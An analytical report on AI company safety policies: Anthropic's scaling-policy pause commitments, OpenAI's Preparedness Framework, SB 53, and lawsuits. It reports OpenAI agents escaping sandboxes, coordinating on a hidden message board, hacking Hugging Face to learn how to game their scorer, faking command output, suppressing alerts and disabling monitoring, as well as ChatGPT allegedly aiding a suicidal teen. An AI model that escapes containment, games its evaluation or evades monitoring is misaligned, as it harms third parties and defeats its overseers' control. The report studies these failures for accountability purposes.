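| CBRN-3 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | Probably ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
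| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It does not cover theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-4 security would have to stop state attackers.

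Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it tested the model against the thresholds. If the testers could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. Staff then wrote a report on whether the safeguards met the required standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advised on the policy.

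The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text. Nobody outside Anthropic can veto a change. By July 2026, the policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year.

The thresholds did affect the product. In May 2025, Anthropic classed all its models as needing only ASL-2 safeguards. By February 2026 it had ASL-3 protections in place, including automated filters against help with weapons, rewards for people who found ways round them, and tighter security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the pressure it put on the company's staff as one of its successes. This counts in favour of voluntary guidelines, since many of the White House commitments never became anything an engineer could build. It is much harder to know how many attacks the filters have prevented.

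### When Anthropic promises to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

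The 2023 promise hardly depended on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote on measuring risk that the existence of other companies' dangerous models "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own to be dangerous. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In that case, the company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions after consulting governments.

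Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would still "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security. But a footnote now said that if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

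In February 2026 the exception became the main rule. Anthropic split the policy into what it would do whatever its rivals did and what it recommended for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
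- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

If one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one.

The 2025 version also required security against theft by states for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, while the 2026 version recommends security of about that strength to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is now to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of important development work, test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and publish risk reports with outside review.

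### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

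Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, regard the revision as the most significant so far. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

The last conclusion goes too far, given the ASL-3 protections, but the critics have a good case on the pause. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so changing the text was within the rules. But in 2023 it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. In 2026 it loosened the central promise because of competition, while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". As with Google's promise on weapons, people who had trusted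 the original wording had no remedy.

The newer text has some advantages. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and the board and the trust must both approve the report if the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks other developers already create. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve safeguards without the board or the trust. A narrow promise the company will keep may also be worth more than a broad one it would abandon under pressure, though this depends on how much of the broad promise the narrow one retains.

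### A game between two companies

Employees of other AI companies see the competitive problem too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 (all the numbers here are invented). They split it evenly if both pause or both continue. If only one continues, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company also expects to lose 5 from a possible catastrophe if both pause, 25 if only one continues and 40 if both do, whichever company causes it. Subtracting these losses gives the following payoffs.

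| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets −5, B gets 55 |
| A continues | A gets 55, B gets −5 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (55 against 45) or continues (10 against −5). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 10 each, when they could have had 45 each if both had paused.

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to A's top row. The 2026 policy is closer to "we will pause if you do", which can work better if B believes it. Suppose A never pauses while B continues, and recognises a genuine pause by B with probability *q*. B then gets 10 by continuing. By pausing it expects

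45*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 50*q* − 5,

which is more than 10 once *q* is above 0.3. So the conditional promise could bring about a pause that neither company would risk alone.

It is hard for a company to tell whether its rival has paused, because training runs are secret. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so a single holdout releases it from the promise. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which they tend not to do. He instead defends a plan in which one company pauses first, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. If this trial pause lasts a tenth as long as the full one, A should lose about 1.5 instead of 15 when B keeps going.

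A law could change the game more simply by imposing a penalty of more than 15 on any company that continued without adequate safeguards. Each company would then do better by pausing, whatever the other did.

In the table, a lone pause hurts A but still reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe from 40 to 25. Anthropic, however, suggests that a lone pause could make the world less safe, which would mean replacing the 25 with a number above 40. That could be true if the company that paused was much more careful than the one that took the lead. But any company that thinks it is the most careful can use the same argument to continue, so the winner's curse that van der Merwe and colleagues describe is a danger here too.

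### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised on the 2023 policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals. By early November 2026, it had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

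These figures matter because of a threshold in the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses it if it can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" double the normal rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. At that rate, it would make two years' progress in one. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, it would instead become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

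The words "or expect" make the policy more cautious here. METR's central estimate was close to a doubling, but its range extended well below that. A company that had to wait for clear observations could therefore argue for months that it had not reached the threshold.

Crossing the line triggers the research projects, logs, tests and outside review in Anthropic's own plan, but it does not require a pause. The two promises to delay don't seem to have applied in late 2026 either, at least as Anthropic worded them in February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", which is not clear evidence of a safe lead. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often know too little about its competitors' safety to tell whether a promise applies.

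### The six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he cited no clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy in the quoted paragraph.

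By waiting six weeks, Anthropic gave up a large part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more powerful to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, and a newly public company has obvious reasons not to announce that a product will be late.

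Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors expected the delay to cost the company little or to help its reputation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of stopping pretraining for six weeks while other research and development continues. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the pause. The company would make up nearly all of the lost time, presumably because researchers can keep improving their methods before the next run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

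The estimate depends on an uncertain model, and its makers favour a much longer pause. The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which is to give Anthropic time to make its weights harder to steal. If Anthropic does this in the six weeks, people are safer even if the next model arrives at almost the same time. Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether Anthropic has done so.

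So Anthropic gave something up to restrain itself, under a version of its policy that apparently did not require it to. That counts against the view that companies never sacrifice anything for safety. It also counts against a suggestion, which Semafor attributes to the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no AI company can slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic managed at least a short delay, and OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. But Anthropic's decision depended on the judgment of the people in charge that autumn. They could have decided otherwise without breaking the policy, and their successors can choose not to delay the next run.

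Amodei does not think such decisions are enough. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, but he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training and releases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. That would rule out Dean Ball's proposal to give companies immunity in exchange for certification. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on liability but considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

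Amodei wants a law that would make all AI companies, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly better model to develop the next one. On its own, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, 14 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the legal version would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the model from Lifland's group to a later milestone, superintelligence, and got delays of 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

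## OpenAI's safety framework and the 2026 agent break-in

Anthropic said no incident had prompted its six-week delay. OpenAI also paused training in 2026, but only after its models had attacked another company. In July, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use a model and software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI already had a risk framework that covered models with hacking skills, so the break-in shows how such a framework performed in a real incident. The break-in led to a lawsuit in which California argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

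### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models in three categories, each with two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
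| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

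For a model rated High in any category, OpenAI promised security controls during development. For the first two categories, it also promised safeguards against misuse before release. Only a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against a misaligned model, and then only before "large-scale internal deployment". If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on these decisions, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

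The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce its adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's clause of the same spring, which did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than its rival. But OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. It did not cite the clause to explain what happened in July.

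A critique published that spring, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it said so little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The critique also raised the concern that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

### The break-in

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and, in most tests, apart from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service and found a way onto the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. When the service went down in early July, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant it was, so staff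 repaired the service and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were online again. Over the next five days, they got into Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI says its own security alarm went off on July 19, and that it linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

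METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

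The agents were mainly trying to get a better score. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers and fail them for cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents gained nothing. Impossible tasks probably made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

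In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Until then, officials could not check what the agent had seen or look for other damage. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The main text of the Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for telling victims.

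### Which of the six conditions failed

OpenAI had warned in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But it set the threshold for severe harm so high that the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach both fell far short. A company could therefore follow such a framework closely and still let its agents break into other people's computers.

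The framework's wording was weakest on models still inside the company. It covered new "deployments", including important agents that only staff used, but OpenAI did not say whether testing a research model counted as deploying it. It covered models in development only if the company's forecasts justified it, and the Safety Advisory Group settled doubtful cases. OpenAI also gave no number for "large-scale", so although twelve hundred agents might qualify, an outsider could not show that OpenAI had broken this rule.

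OpenAI also tested models before many of their safeguards were in place, because it used the tests to decide which safeguards a model needed. It deliberately ran the tests with reduced protections to find out what the model could do. That was reasonable while models were too weak to hurt anyone during a test, but by 2026 the test itself had become dangerous.

OpenAI had safeguards that might have helped. It used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its major training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. It also says that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had by then used the incident to improve the monitors, so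 the July versions might have done worse.

The framework did bind the company that caused the harm, since OpenAI wrote it. But it set no penalty for ignoring a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's clearest failure was not building its protections into the tests. The vague rule on internal models made this omission easier to overlook.

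### Pauses and new controls

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted them one by one. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

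OpenAI gave two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Either way, the company accepted added costs. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

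Astra also tested the promise to halt development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. Since August, when OpenAI first thought this possible, it had let some Astra training and testing continue under its strictest controls and kept much of the rest paused. Whether this kept the promise depends on what counts as having "specified" safeguards, because OpenAI had only promised to halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard it wrote itself.

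A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. So the August repairs had not fully contained the models, but this time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the system that followed:

- The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.
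- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before public release.

OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Airlines and nuclear plants use similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and its guidelines are a first step toward them.

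These measures address the main gap of July because they apply to models that nobody outside the company uses. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is much more specific than the framework's "robust and effective safeguards", but it may still not be enough. OpenAI reported in the autumn that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

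### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can compare the new rules with the old ones, but they generally cannot confirm that a training run is offline, that staff answer alerts in time or that a pause covered every job it should have. An auditor could easily check the 35-second limit by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could do this if OpenAI let them.

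The METR and Redwood investigation was more independent than anything the 2023 pledges produced. The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. But three people had only six days on site, according to METR's opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR adds that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

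OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt explains that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the planned repairs. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* complained that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and one wanted them to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but very little about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

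### SB 53, duty by duty

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, gives such promises some legal force. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets a dollar threshold at least 100 times higher.

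| Duty, as enacted | What the company still decides |
|---|---|
| **Framework.** Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, including risk from models used internally. Review it yearly, and explain any material change within 30 days. | Which thresholds, tests and safeguards to adopt, and when to change them |
| **Release reports.** Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment. | How demanding the assessment is, and what to redact for security or trade secrets |
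| **Internal use.** Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months. | How to assess the risk, and whether to propose another reasonable schedule |
| **Incident reports.** Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. | In the first instance, whether an event meets the definition |
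| **Honesty.** Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework. | How much to say in the first place (the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith) |
| **Whistleblowers.** Do not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and give them an anonymous internal channel. | How to respond to the concern |
| **Penalties.** Pay up to $1 million per violation, in a case that only the attorney general can bring. | Whether the fine is worth avoiding |

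The first duty is the most important, because it makes breaking a published framework unlawful. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and a vague framework is easier to obey. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A single maximum fine would be at most a quarter of what experts think OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the break-in.

It is unclear whether the July attack counted as a critical safety incident. The statute covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, which might qualify, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to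 deceive humans. The Medicare breach probably fits the definition even less, and even if it did fit, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older and broader laws. These are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets the state stop interference with rights that a whole community shares.

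Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and continued despite signs that its safeguards were inadequate. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

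OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general. A separate suit supports his point about the other labs. Four advocacy groups filed it that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and cites press coverage attributing this to an Anthropic model. But OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards could still be false even if other companies have the same problem.

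To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them or lost money. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other model use involving tools, which may help the state. OpenAI can answer that its earlier statements accurately described the monitoring it did have and never promised complete coverage, so the exact wording of those statements will matter a great deal.

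The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, but the July attack lasted about two and a half days and mainly hurt one company. Bonta therefore has to persuade the court that continued testing endangers everyone who depends on connected computers. The 80 incidents support that argument. OpenAI can reply that its new controls have dealt with the danger, but relying on that defense would give the company a legal reason to keep them.

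The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The order may matter most, because OpenAI could no longer drop the safeguards it required whenever it liked.

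### Whether good records help a careful company

Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, which helps show that it knew the danger, and its account of the break-in describes signs that staff missed from May onwards.

A company may avoid looking for dangers because it fears creating such evidence, but how much its records hurt it depends on how it responds to what it finds. In an invented example that leaves out the company's other losses, suppose a testing system has a 50% chance of having a flaw that would cause $30 million of harm to other people. Looking for the flaw costs $1 million and fixing it costs $12 million. If the company never looks, victims have a 40% chance of winning full damages. If it finds the flaw and ignores it, its records raise that chance to 80%.

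| Company's choice | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Does not look | 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = $6 million |
| Looks and fixes | 1 + 0.5 × 12 = $7 million |
| Looks and ignores | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = $13 million |

Records hurt a company most when it finds a danger and does nothing, as they should. But the company's cheapest choice is not to look, even though this leaves others with $15 million of expected harm. If courts treated failing to look as careless in itself, and victims' chance of winning rose to 60%, not looking would cost the company $9 million, so it would look and fix the flaw instead.

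A safety case can be a good defence for a company that does act, because it shows what staff knew, which precautions they considered and why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI's new reviews could provide such a defence if staff can use them to stop a run. If managers overrule the reviews without good reason, the same documents would help the case against the company. Protecting honest incident reports from use in court would encourage companies to write them, but it would also deprive victims of some of the evidence they need. A narrower rule could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report and fix problems, without limiting victims' claims.

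SB 53 has a similar weakness, since its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident. A company that hardly monitors its agents may never discover one and so never have to report it. A legal duty to monitor powerful models during testing would remove that advantage over companies that monitor closely.

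## ChatGPT's rules for teenagers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so it does not cover a teenager who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die. For such conversations, the company relies on its Model Spec and on safeguards in the product. It introduced many of its safeguards for teenagers after a family sued in August 2025 over their son's suicide. A year later, testers ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a large package of teen protections. Their results are unusually direct evidence of whether a company's safety promises work in the product people use.

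### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide for months. In August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes an NBC News interview in which Maria Raine said ChatGPT knew her son had a suicide plan and did nothing about it.

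The family's *Complaint* makes seven claims. Four allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, with each allegation made both under strict liability and under negligence. Under strict liability, the parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A fifth claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which California later used to sue over the Hugging Face break-in. The last two seek damages for Adam's death and for the claims he could have brought himself.

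On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This is a serious weakness because people in distress may well talk longest. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found the same problem in an assessment that October.

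In an amended complaint, the parents also accuse OpenAI of loosening its rules. They allege that older guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, that the Model Spec of May 2024 required it to keep the conversation going, and that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of forbidden topics and told the model to treat the subject with care. A reasonable argument for such a change is that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person more alone. But the change also made a user's safety depend on ChatGPT responding well every time.

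In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards and using the product without a parent's consent. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took care, but they also suggest that the safeguard was too weak for this user, because the conversation continued after each one. The consent argument seems weaker, since OpenAI still did not verify parental permission at sign-up a year later.

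Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy organisation, announced seven more suits in November 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated 13 cases, including Raine's, in January 2026. By December 1 there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, because OpenAI argues that it is a service and that product liability law does not apply.

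Many of the alleged victims were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases that the lawyers discussed when they asked for coordination. Five involved deaths, and three of the people who died were 23, 26 and 48, so rules for teenagers would not have covered them.

### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

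OpenAI added its main teen protections over the next year. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment that later tested them, describes how they work. (The Institute is part of Common Sense Media.)

| Date | Measure | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Parents can block use at set times ("Quiet Hours"), switch off features such as voice mode and memory, and receive alerts about some dangerous chats | The parent and teen linking their accounts |
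| January 2026 | Age prediction | A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, hours of use, topics and stated age | A correct and reasonably quick estimate |
| Updated August 2026 | Under-18 section of the Model Spec | Restricts how ChatGPT talks to minors | The model following the rules |
| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Adds a sensitive-content filter that teens can't turn off, study tools, break reminders and alerts about eating disorders | OpenAI knowing or suspecting that the user is 13 to 17 |

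The under-18 rules are fairly specific for AI guidelines. ChatGPT should not suggest that it has feelings for a young user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should also refuse to act out sexual or violent scenes in the first person, even if the content is mild. An outsider with a test account can check whether ChatGPT follows most of these rules, whereas outsiders could check few of the commitments in the 2023 White House pledge.

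Parental alerts also depend on families linking their accounts. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt them. To take invented figures, if one family in five linked its accounts and alerts went out in half of those families' real crises, parents would be alerted to only one crisis in ten. A default such as the content filter reaches many more teenagers because parents don't have to set it up.

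Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The Focal also reports an allegation that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. His father told reporters that the family had felt he was "totally safe", and parents who see no danger have little reason to look for an alert system.

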